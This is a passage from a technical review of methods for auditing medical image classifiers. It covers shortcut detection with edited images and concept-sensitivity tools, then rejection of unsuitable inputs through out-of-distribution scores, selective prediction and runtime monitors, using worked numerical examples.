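| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Except for hernia, the gains were much smaller in Spain, and the score for masses fell slightly. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from removing shortcuts. RoentMod's generator was trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital, so the synthetic images may have carried information from a second source of patients. Ark+, which was trained on several collections of real images, still did better than the new network on five of the six findings in PadChest, with an AUROC of 0.877 for pneumonia.

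When the researchers repeated the test with RoentMod, the new network reacted much less to unrelated findings. That is encouraging but not surprising, since RoentMod had also made the network's training images. Each edit had added only one finding, and the network now tended to underrate a disease when another was present. Hospital patients often have several conditions at once, so the network could miss one of them.

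### Checks on the edits themselves

An auditor has to show that an edit changed only what it was supposed to before blaming the classifier for a change in score. Subtracting the original image from the edited one reveals changes too faint to see, and readers who don't know the intended edit can list the visible ones. Both checks are worth doing. Cooke and colleagues report that pixel values changed only in the correct part of the chest, which is hard to reconcile with the many enlarged hearts their readers found. If the generator was trained against the classifier, adding an irrelevant mark such as the red dot tests whether the generator alters things the classifier ignores.

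The auditor also needs a control edit of equal size. With RoentMod, the auditor could run the same X-ray through the generator with a description of a normal chest, at settings that change the image by about as much. If adding a hernia raises the oedema score by 30 percentile points and the control raises it by 25, only about 5 points could be due to the hernia. The rest would come from the editing.

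Each finding then needs to be checked with a second method that doesn't share the generator's weaknesses. DeGrave and colleagues retrained one generator and found that it altered the same main features, but this only rules out an accident of one training run. Their colour shift was a stronger check because it used no generator. For hair, a clinic could photograph moles before and after shaving the surrounding skin, as the surgical-ink study did before and after marking the skin. Skin grooves can't be removed, so the auditor would have to compare scores for benign moles with and without prominent grooves, in patients of similar age and on the same part of the body.

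## Measuring which named concepts drive the output

Researchers use "concept" to mean a visual property that people have a name for, such as "skin grooves" or "irregular border". Skin grooves are hard to edit in a photograph, but an auditor with access to a model's parameters can look for them in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for an image. If photographs with prominent grooves share a pattern in those numbers, the auditor can calculate how strengthening that pattern would change the melanoma score.

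This approach is much faster than asking people to compare altered images, since software can test 20,000 concepts in about a minute and a half. But the result is useful only if the software has measured the named concept.

### From a concept to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes how to find a concept in a network's activations. The auditor collects images that show the concept and random images for comparison, runs both groups through the network and records the activations at one layer. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. If the layer had only two activations, each image could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and the classifier's boundary would be a straight line between the groups. The concept direction is perpendicular to that line and points towards the images with the concept.

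The next step is to measure how much the output changes along that direction. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, average this over N images:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · v

Here aᵢ stands for the activations of image i, S is the model's score, and v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇S lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The dot means to multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add the results.

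Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂. They average (1, 1) for photographs without surgical ink and (4, 5) for photographs with it. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so if both groups scatter evenly around their averages, v is (0.6, 0.8). Two models that share this layer but calculate their scores differently could give these results:

| Melanoma score | Without ink | With ink | Sensitivity to ink |
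|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ + 2a₂ | 3 | 14 | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 |
| 4a₁ − 3a₂ | 1 | 1 | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 |

Ink is equally easy to detect in both models, but only the top one uses it. If we tested only whether the concept can be detected, we would wrongly conclude that the other model also relies on ink. Glocker and colleagues warned about this mistake with race.

A sensitivity near zero doesn't always mean that the model ignores the concept. If hair raises the score in half of the images and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, the average is zero. Like gradient heat maps, the calculation can also miss a feature whose effect has already reached its maximum.

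The choice of example images can also bias the result. If all the inked examples are melanomas and the unmarked ones are not, the direction will point partly towards melanoma, and any competent classifier will seem sensitive to ink. Using photographs of the same moles before and after marking would avoid this.

### Finding features without a list

An auditor can use concept directions to test only the concepts that somebody thought of. The auditor could instead look at individual neurons, the units that each produce one activation, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons.

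Two neurons can store three features if the features rarely occur together. Suppose ink adds (1, 0) to the activations, hair adds (−0.5, 0.87) and a ruler adds (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron reacts to all three and the second to hair and rulers, so neither corresponds to a single feature, though each feature still has its own direction.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of features:

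a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength in the image. Training adjusts the directions to make the sum as accurate as possible while allowing only a few strengths to be nonzero. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used sparse autoencoders with ten times as many features as the layer had activations. For most of their networks, this gave 7,680 features, with 38 allowed to be nonzero for each image patch.

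The auditor can calculate the output's sensitivity to each d in the same way as for a concept direction. But the features have no names, and nobody can inspect thousands of them by hand for every model.

### Searching a melanoma model by text

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate the naming. They use CLIP, a vision-language model that doesn't write answers but converts images and text into comparable embeddings. A picture of a ruler and the word "ruler" get similar embeddings. SemanticLens works as follows:

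1. For each neuron, find the images that activate it most and crop them to the part responsible.
2. Run the crops through CLIP and average their embeddings, which gives the neuron an embedding of its own. On everyday photographs, 30 crops were enough for a stable average.
3. To search for a concept, embed its name and rank the neurons by similarity to it.
4. Write one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts, and find each neuron's best match on each list.
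5. Calculate how much each neuron contributes to the output for each class.

The match between neuron k and a list is

alignment = max over concepts c of [s(c, k) − s(∅, k)]

where s is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and ∅ is an empty phrase that serves as a baseline. If a neuron's similarity is 0.30 to "ruler" and 0.22 to the empty phrase, its alignment with "ruler" is 0.08. Neurons that match neither list need a person to look at their images. The method also works on the features from a sparse autoencoder.

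The researchers tried this on a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, trained to separate melanoma from other skin lesions. They replaced the general CLIP with one trained on skin images. Their valid concepts followed the ABCDE rule, with "crusty surface" used in place of E (change over time). The spurious concepts included hair, plasters, red skin, rulers and skin markings.

The network had neurons for expected features, such as irregular streaks and a blue-white veil (a hazy film of colour over a lesion), but also for red skin, blue plasters and the scale bars on rulers. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", meaning not melanoma, and rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma.

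Dreyer and colleagues then tried correcting the network in two ways. They either removed the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the layer, that matched these artefacts, or retrained the network on cleaned images with artefacts pasted in at random. Both raised accuracy on images without artefacts, from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanomas. But when the researchers added rulers, plasters or a red tint to clean test images, removing the neurons made the network only slightly less sensitive to these additions, while retraining made it much less sensitive. The 40 neurons therefore held only part of the information about the artefacts, and an auditor who measured only those neurons would have underestimated how much the network depended on the artefacts.

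The red tint also raises doubts about which way redness pushes the score. Adding the tint lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%, even after the neurons were removed. If redness counts towards "other", the tint should have made the correct answer more likely for these images. The tint may have reddened the lesions as well as the skin, or the contribution scores may be misleading. An auditor shouldn't report which way a feature pushes the score until the contribution scores agree with the results of altering the image.

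Testing one concept at a time can also understate a problem. In a network that classifies everyday photographs, SemanticLens found that neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people contributed to the label "ox". Generated images with only one of these concepts had much lower "ox" scores than real photographs of oxen, with an AUROC above 0.98 for separating the two sets. When the images combined all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time.

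### Concepts that merely accompany the output

An auditor without access to a model's activations can still check which concepts tend to appear when the model's score is high. MA-MONET does this for skin images. It builds on MONET, a CLIP-style model that *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* describes as trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed and textbooks. MONET scores each image for each concept, and MA-MONET compares those scores with the outputs of the model under audit. MONET's labels seem fairly good, since *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, reports that dermatologists verified its ability to annotate concepts.

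Even with perfect labels, a correlation can mislead. Suppose a pneumonia model uses only haze in the lungs, and scores 0.9 when it finds haze and 0.1 otherwise. An auditor tests it at a hospital where one style of corner marker happens to be common among pneumonia patients:

| X-rays | Number with the marker | Number without the marker | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 45 | 5 | 0.9 |
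| Without pneumonia | 5 | 45 | 0.1 |

The average score is 0.82 with the marker and 0.18 without it, a correlation of 0.8, but erasing the marker would not change the score. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis would show this, because the score in each row is the same with and without the marker. This comparison needs reliable labels and enough patients in the smaller groups.

Janizek and colleagues designed Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) to avoid this problem. It uses a CLIP model to score how well a few hundred images match each of up to 20,000 common English words plus medical terms. For each word, it finds the direction in the audited model's activations that best predicts those scores, then applies the sensitivity formula. The audited models answer in text, so S is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant".

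To compare the two approaches, the researchers trained models on simple drawings in which they controlled two features. One feature always appeared with the positive label. The other appeared in 10% of positive training images and 90% of negative ones, so it should have lowered the score. In the audit images, the second feature instead appeared in 80% of positive images and 20% of negative ones. VCR gave it a negative sensitivity in 92% of 60 trials. The correlation between CLIP scores and outputs, used as a stand-in for MA-MONET, was negative in only 18%.

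The comparison favors VCR a little because it counts any negative sign as correct, even though some models may have ignored the second feature. The first feature alone was enough to learn the training labels. When the audit images resembled the training images, the correlation worked slightly better than VCR. VCR also failed on features defined by position, such as whether a shape was on the left or the right, and a heat map would be a better tool for those.

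VCR's significance test is also too lenient. It repeats the analysis on resampled versions of the same images and treats the repeats as independent measurements. Enough repeats would make almost any concept significant, even without new images.

The findings on skin images are more convincing because Janizek and colleagues tested them by changing the pictures. In a small open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, two of the concepts that raised the score for "malignant" were really ink marks. The researchers drew purple dots on generated pictures of bare skin. On dark skin, the dots raised the score whether or not the prompt included example photographs with their diagnoses. On light skin, they raised it only when the prompt had no examples. An auditor should therefore test a vision-language model with the prompt that doctors will use, because the prompt can change which shortcuts affect its output.

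In a related model, concepts linked to faces and scalps lowered the score, and generated pictures of faces and scalps did too. None of these test pictures contained a lesion, so they don't show how much the background would affect the score for a real melanoma.

### One phrase for 20 diagnoses

In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 376,194 distinct phrases from radiologists' reports on chest and abdominal CT scans. These phrases serve as the concepts. Their system describes a new scan by its similarity to every phrase, and a simple linear model predicts diagnoses from that description. The researchers tested it on 2,612 scans of the lung arteries and 221 phenotypes, defined as groups of diagnosis codes from health records.

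To see what each prediction rested on, they compared its weights, w, with the direction of each phrase, e:

alignment = average of w · e over 20 training runs

Only 97 different phrases ranked first across the 221 phenotypes. One phrase, describing calcified deposits in the walls of the aorta and coronary arteries, ranked first for 20 phenotypes as different as osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Another, about widened bile ducts, ranked first for 15, including ventilator dependence.

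Calcium in the arteries increases with age, and so do many diagnoses. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first phrase reflects age-related disease of the heart and blood vessels. This signal can improve predictions of urinary infection without being evidence of one. Other leading phrases described drains and stents, which show that a patient has been treated, like the chest drain in a pneumothorax model.

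As the researchers acknowledge, the audit doesn't show that calcification changed any patient's prediction. The alignment formula doesn't use individual scans. Phrases with similar meanings also have similar directions, so the top phrase represents a group of similar phrases. To confirm the finding, an auditor could compare predictions for patients of the same age with and without calcified arteries.

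For 86 phenotypes, Wu and colleagues also limited the system to phrases that clinicians would accept as related. The average AUROC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 when the system used all the phrases. This suggests that acceptable evidence can be enough for prediction, but it doesn't prove that the system stopped using calcification. The system calculates every phrase's similarity to a scan from the same 768 numbers. The typical restricted list still had 1,744 phrases, so their similarities could together preserve most of the information in those numbers under more acceptable names.

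### An agent that forms its own hypotheses

A list of words, however long, is still a list. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, let a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose what to test. Their agent needs only the audited model's scores:

1. It looks at the images that score highest for a target such as "teddy bear" and proposes a feature that the model may rely on, such as a classroom setting.
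2. It generates or edits images to test the idea, and revises it until it reaches a conclusion.
3. Another instance of the language model writes descriptions of new images, all with a teddy bear, some in a classroom and some elsewhere. An image generator produces them.
4. If the two sets don't get clearly different scores, the agent reviews the results and starts again. In the teddy bear example, it noticed that high scores went with children playing with the bear and not with classrooms as such.

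It may run up to ten rounds but usually stopped after two to four.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial detectors with 18 kinds of planted reliance. One detector gave birds its full score only if there was a beach behind them. The agent's explanations predicted the detectors' scores better than explanations from three methods that didn't review their own conclusions. But when a language model judged which explanation was closer to the truth, it preferred the agent's only 59% to 62% of the time for strong reliances, where 50% would mean no preference.

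The agent was much worse at finding two features that the same detector relied on. When a detector needed both features, such as a wooden bench and a beach, the agent found both in four of five cases. When either feature was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. If a melanoma model responded to either ink or rulers, the agent could miss one of them for the same reason. If it found only ink, an auditor could run it again on images without ink to look for other features.

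The benchmark also leaves out the hardest cases, which are reliances on features that have no name. The researchers created most of the planted reliances by giving a text description to another vision-language model, so those all had names. The agent did worse on unusual reliances, such as an apron detector that prefers aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations may limit what it considers.

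On real models, the agent reported that YOLOv8, an object detector for driving, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This would matter most when someone steps into the road away from a crosswalk. But generated street scenes with crosswalks may also show pedestrians more clearly, so a developer should confirm the result by erasing the crosswalk from real photographs and leaving the pedestrian unchanged.

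### Wrong names and features nobody can describe

Labelling software gives a feature the closest name in its vocabulary, which may be wrong. VCR labelled ink marks on skin "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", the medical terms for bleeding under the skin. A dermatologist who read only the list might have accepted "purpura" as a real skin finding and missed the shortcut. Janizek and colleagues found the mistake by looking at the images that most activated the concept. Similarly, "hair" turned out to mean scalps, and "wiring" on chest X-rays meant pacemaker wires and ECG leads.

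Poorly chosen concept names can also hide a feature. In the experiments with drawings, Janizek and colleagues expected the concepts "empty" and "filled" to matter, but neither was significant. The model's features matched "loops" and "spots" instead. An auditor who had searched only for the expected words would have concluded that the model didn't use the difference between empty and filled.

People may do no better with some features. Colin and colleagues tested this with features from six vision transformers, two trained on labelled photographs and four foundation models trained in other ways. Participants saw the images that most activated a feature, with heat maps showing where it was active, and a synthetic picture designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. Others described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from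 1 to 5. The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | Locating (chance = 50) | Description match (chance = 0.19) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

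The locating score is 100 for a click on the hottest point of the heat map and 50 for a click on a point of average heat, so it isn't a percentage of correct clicks.

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the labelled model of the same size, on both tasks. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but those features were the hardest to locate and among the hardest to describe. An expert's confidence in a name is therefore poor evidence that the name is right. More accurate models weren't reliably easier or harder to understand, but features concentrated in small areas were easier to locate and describe. Six models are too few to show how general these patterns are.

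The participants also weren't specialists, and the images were everyday photographs, so a radiologist might do better with features from X-rays. A CLIP model scored how well each description matched the images, so a correct description would have scored poorly if CLIP couldn't recognise the match. The ranking of models was similar with six other such scorers, though they may fail on some of the same descriptions.

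Medical shortcuts such as scanner noise or an overall colour tint cover the whole image, so they are likely to be among the hardest features for people to locate. To check the software's name for a feature, an auditor can show two specialists the images that activate it most and least, without revealing the name, and ask each to describe the difference independently. If they agree, the auditor can change that property in new images and see whether the score changes. If they disagree or see no difference, the auditor puts the feature on the undecided list without a name.

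## Rejecting images the model should not judge

Even a model that relies only on expected features will sometimes receive an image it can't judge, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest model by mistake. It will return a score anyway, unless the system around it can reject the image. Input rejection means withholding the model's output and either passing the image to a person or asking for a new one. The model's coverage is the share of incoming images for which its output is not withheld.

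A system might reject an image for three reasons, and each calls for a different response:

- The image is unreadable, perhaps because the patient moved. Someone should take it again.
- The image lies outside the model's intended use. It may show the wrong body part, or come from a device or a group of patients the developers did not plan for. Retaking it won't help, so the patient needs a different assessment.
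- The image is suitable, but the model is likely to be wrong about it. A specialist should read it.

Poor image quality, likely errors and unfamiliar kinds of image need separate checks. For example, a child's chest X-ray sent to a model for adults may be perfectly sharp, and the model may even be right about it, but nobody has tested the model on children. *MaRS* (2026) tests detection methods using adult X-rays as the familiar images and children's as the unfamiliar ones.

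### Why one confidence score is not enough

The simplest warning sign is a low value for the model's highest class probability. A classifier computes a raw score, f_c(x), for each class c and turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

confidence = the largest p_c(x)

A model whose only classes are "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" has to divide the full probability between them, even for an image of a knee. Nothing in its training forces that split to be close to 50:50, so its confidence may be high.

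Shortcuts make this worse. If the drain detector receives an X-ray of an abdomen with a surgical drain in it, it will report a collapsed lung with high confidence, because the only feature it uses is present. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) gives the example of a model that relies on a background of water and therefore classifies a boat with high confidence, even though it has no class for boats. The paper proves that such images can receive arbitrarily high confidence. It also finds that they are hard to detect, even with methods that work well on unsuitable images without the shortcut.

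A surgical model shows the same overconfidence in practice. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it answered "grasper" on familiar video, its average confidence was 79%. On video of robotic kidney operations on pigs, with instruments it had never seen, its average confidence in that answer rose to 94%. Rejecting low-confidence answers would have discarded some correct answers while keeping the wrong ones.

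### Checking the file and the picture

Some unsuitable images are easy to catch without running the model. Medical images usually come in the DICOM format, which stores details such as the body part, the machine and the patient's age along with the picture. Software can compare these details with the model's intended use and, for example, reject a child's X-ray if the model is meant for adults.

But staff enter many of these details by hand, and *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* notes that errors and gaps are frequent. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found that one field, the description of the image series, gave the direction of the X-rays for only 56.5% of 22,274 images. Where it did, relying on it would have mislabelled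 a side view as a frontal one in 2.9% of cases. A system that needs frontal views should therefore check the image as well.

Selby and colleagues built a pipeline for this called AutoQC, and developed and tested it on chest X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. They used two large collections, from the United Kingdom and Spain, for development and kept three others for testing. The pipeline combines ordinary image processing with trained networks. It removes lettering, crops empty borders, corrects rotation, checks the image's proportions and flags poor-quality images for a radiologist to review.

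On the test images, the quality score caught only 34.0% of poor-quality X-rays and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the good ones. It mostly missed scratches and missing pixels, which were common in one collection. It caught 100% of the other poor-quality images (95% interval 97.0% to 100%), including blurred, low-contrast and badly framed ones. Because a quality check can reliably detect some faults and rarely detect others, an auditor needs separate results for each fault.

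AutoQC is meant to clean up image collections before anyone trains a model on them. It took about 17 seconds per image on a server with 100 processors, which is acceptable for an archive but may be too slow for a busy clinic.

### Choosing a threshold

Most checks give a score, so someone has to set the threshold at which the system rejects an image. Suppose a hospital sends a model 10,000 images, of which 600 are unsuitable. The check catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the other 9,400. It rejects 1,010 images in total, 540 unsuitable and 470 suitable. The model judges the other 8,990, including 60 unsuitable ones, so its coverage is 89.9%.

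The check lowers the share of unsuitable images reaching the model from 6% to 0.7%, but almost half of its rejections are mistakes. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The table assumes that the check's scores follow a bell curve of the same width for suitable and unsuitable images:

| Suitable images wrongly rejected | Unsuitable images caught | Total rejected | Unsuitable images let through |
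|---|---|---|---|
| 94 (1%) | 438 (73%) | 532 | 162 |
| 470 (5%) | 540 (90%) | 1,010 | 60 |
| 940 (10%) | 570 (95%) | 1,510 | 30 |
| 1,880 (20%) | 588 (98%) | 2,468 | 12 |

With each step down the table, the hospital wrongly rejects more suitable images for each extra unsuitable one it catches. The number rises from about four between the first two rows to 52 between the last two. Whether a further step is worthwhile depends on what happens to patients whose images are rejected and how much harm a wrong output would do.

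The balance also depends on how common unsuitable images are. If only 100 of the 10,000 were unsuitable, the original threshold would catch 90 of them and wrongly reject 495 suitable images, so 85% of rejections would be mistakes. A threshold chosen on a test set with many unsuitable images may therefore reject far too many images in a clinic that produces few unsuitable ones.

### Scores for unfamiliar images

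File and quality checks can miss a clear picture of the wrong thing, and the model's confidence can be misleading. Researchers have proposed many other scores for detecting out-of-distribution images, which differ from those the model was trained on. Most of these scores can be calculated from an already trained network.

The energy score uses the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives the formula:

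E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T)

T is a constant, usually 1. Familiar images should have lower energy. Suppose a two-class model gives one image raw scores of 5 and 1, and another image raw scores of 1 and −3. The scores differ by 4 in both cases, so the model's confidence is 98.2% each time. But the energy is −5.02 for the first image and −1.02 for the second, so an energy threshold could accept the first and reject the second, which has weaker scores. The threshold doesn't help with the abdominal drain, which would produce strong raw scores as well as high confidence.

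The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, usually the activations just before the final layer. The auditor runs the training images through the network and calculates the average features, μ_c, for each class. The distance for a new image with features z is then:

d(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Some versions use one matrix for all classes and others use one per class. Dividing by the variation gives the same difference more weight in a feature that varies little than in one that varies a lot.

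For example, suppose a class has two unrelated features, both with an average of 0, and with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image at (3, 0) has a distance of 3²/1² = 9. An image at (0, 10) is further away in a straight line, but its distance is only 10²/10² = 1, because the second feature often varies that much.

### How the scores compare on medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods on 14 medical data sets. They trained one network to recognise dividing cells on tissue slides, one to recognise surgical instruments and one to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The unsuitable images in the table below were fairly similar to the suitable ones, and included slides of other cancers, operations with different instruments, and brain scans showing strokes or tumours. The first three columns give the AUROC for telling suitable from unsuitable images. The last column gives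 the average share of unsuitable images that a method let through when it accepted 95% of the suitable ones.

| Score | Tissue slides | Surgery videos | Brain scans | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 51.3% |
| ViM (features and raw scores) | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 48.8% |
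| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 12.0% |

Rejecting 5% of images at random would let through 95% of the unsuitable ones, so the first two scores were barely better than chance here. In the hospital with 600 unsuitable images, rejecting images by highest class probability would let through about 550 of them, and the best method would let through about 72.

The best method's results are less impressive than they look, and Gutbrod and colleagues themselves call them potentially misleading. The method combines distances from several layers, using weights that the researchers set with examples of unsuitable images, which a hospital may not have. It also reacts strongly to the equipment. It perfectly separated scans made on an unfamiliar MRI scanner from familiar ones, although both showed the same kinds of patients. It did much worse on slides that showed a different cancer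 but came from the same scanner and laboratory as the training images. The system might therefore reject every patient's scan from a hospital's new scanner but accept an unsuitable image from the old one.

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) also found the Mahalanobis distance consistently better than energy or class probability. But a survey, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), reports that this distance tends to do well when the setting of an image changes and poorly when the content does. In one comparison in the survey, its performance dropped sharply on chest X-rays, perhaps because networks represent different diagnoses more similarly than different everyday objects.

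Results on everyday photographs are a poor guide to choosing a method. Gutbrod and colleagues found that methods based on class scores did better than feature-based methods on photographs but worse on medical images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that all these families of methods get worse when the training images come from a single field, such as medical imaging.

A method can also be good at finding unusual images but bad at finding wrong answers. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They then tested the networks on 478 images with rulers or annotations. The table gives the AUROC for detecting these images and for separating correct from incorrect diagnoses.

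| Images and network | Unusual images: confidence | Unusual images: Mahalanobis | Wrong answers: confidence | Wrong answers: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

Confidence was nearly useless for detecting a ruler or an annotation, as was the Mahalanobis distance for detecting errors on the breast images. *VOLTA* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where many methods were better than class probability at finding unfamiliar images but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

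None of these figures is high enough to rely on. If the scores follow a bell curve, a check with an AUROC of 0.77 that wrongly rejects 5% of suitable images catches only about 27% of the unsuitable ones. To catch 90%, it would have to reject about 59% of the suitable images too.

Anthony and Kamnitsas also erased each ruler or annotation by hand, covering it with pixels from the same picture, to see whether it had affected the diagnosis. Some diagnoses were correct only while the artefact was present. After the researchers rejected low-confidence predictions, these diagnoses made up a larger share of the remainder. Rejection had improved accuracy but made the accepted predictions more dependent on an irrelevant feature, which an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

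They recommend rejecting images with a large Mahalanobis distance first and then rejecting low-confidence predictions among the rest. In their tests, this gave more accurate predictions with less influence from artefacts, but it rejected more images than either check alone.

### Error against coverage

Selective prediction deals with suitable images that the model is likely to get wrong. The software gives the model's answer when the model's confidence is above a threshold and passes the other images to a person. Each threshold gives a coverage, which is the share of images accepted, and a selective risk, which is the error rate among those images. Plotting selective risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the risk–coverage curve.

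Suppose a model judges five images. In order of confidence, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

| Images accepted | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

The area under the curve (AURC) summarises the whole range. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it as the average risk over all N possible numbers of accepted images:

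AURC = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ

Rᵢ is the error rate among the i most confident answers. Here the AURC is 0.197, and lower is better. But an accurate model has a low AURC even if its confidence is uninformative, because it makes few errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) therefore subtracts the lowest AURC possible with the same number of errors. Here that minimum is 0.13, which the model would have reached if its two wrong answers had been its least confident, so the excess is 0.067.

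The AURC also weights errors near the top of the ranking heavily, because an error there raises the risk at every later point. With 1,000 images, an error on the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as one halfway down the list. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also reports the area under the generalised risk curve (AUGRC). Generalised risk divides the accepted errors by all images instead of only the accepted ones, so the top error adds only about twice as much as the one halfway down.

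Values of the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) from different studies may not be comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that combining the predictions of five separately trained models can give a quite different AURC from averaging the models' individual AURCs, because each model's confidence has its own scale. An auditor choosing a threshold needs the curve itself anyway, since a hospital will use only one point on it.

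Like accuracy, the curve can hide missed diagnoses. In the emergency department, the drain detector's selective risk would be only about 2% at any coverage, even though it misses every collapsed lung. Plotting sensitivity against coverage would show these misses. The test images also have to resemble those seen in use, because a test set with no unsuitable images can't show how the model handles them.

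Some systems combine several signals. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* uses a logistic formula to combine how far the model's score is from its threshold with how much its answers differ when the software slightly alters the image. The second signal could expose a model that is confident only because of some fragile detail, but it would not expose the drain detector, whose answers are stable under small changes.

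### Stated operating conditions in aviation

In safety engineering, the conditions under which a system is meant to work are its operational design domain. For an automated landing system, they might include the weather, the light and the aircraft's position and speed. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply the idea to a network that finds the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They distinguish three monitors:

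| Monitor | What it checks | Example on approach |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether conditions are within the stated limits | Fog is thicker than the system allows |
| Out-of-distribution | Whether the image resembles the training data | The weather is allowed, but the runway has unfamiliar markings |
| Out-of-model-scope | Whether this particular model is likely to fail | The image looks ordinary, but the predicted runway jumps between frames |

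Instruments other than the camera can supply much of what the monitor for operating conditions needs, such as the aircraft's position and speed. A shortcut in the network can't distort that part of the check, which is an advantage over scores based only on the image. Engineers can also translate the operating limits into properties of the image, for instance by using the aircraft's position to calculate the runway's expected geometry in the picture.

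Stated limits are still incomplete. Developers often use a learned model because they can't specify every condition, and a model can fail on an ordinary image within the limits or succeed on an unfamiliar one. Dario and colleagues therefore treat the monitors as complementary.

Self-driving cars also need to recognise images they should not judge. Bennaceur and colleagues suggest that a car should not drive itself in extreme fog, but this works only if an onboard system can detect such fog. Cars and aircraft can't set an image aside for a specialist to read later, so a rejection has to trigger a safe response within seconds, such as slowing down or abandoning the landing. A false rejection can also be dangerous if it makes a car brake sharply in traffic.

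### What rejections did in eye clinics

The best-known field study of rejection is old, but it shows problems that no benchmark measures. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using a Google model to look for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. Before the clinics had the model, nurses sent these photographs to specialists elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for an answer, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The model could in principle answer within ten minutes.

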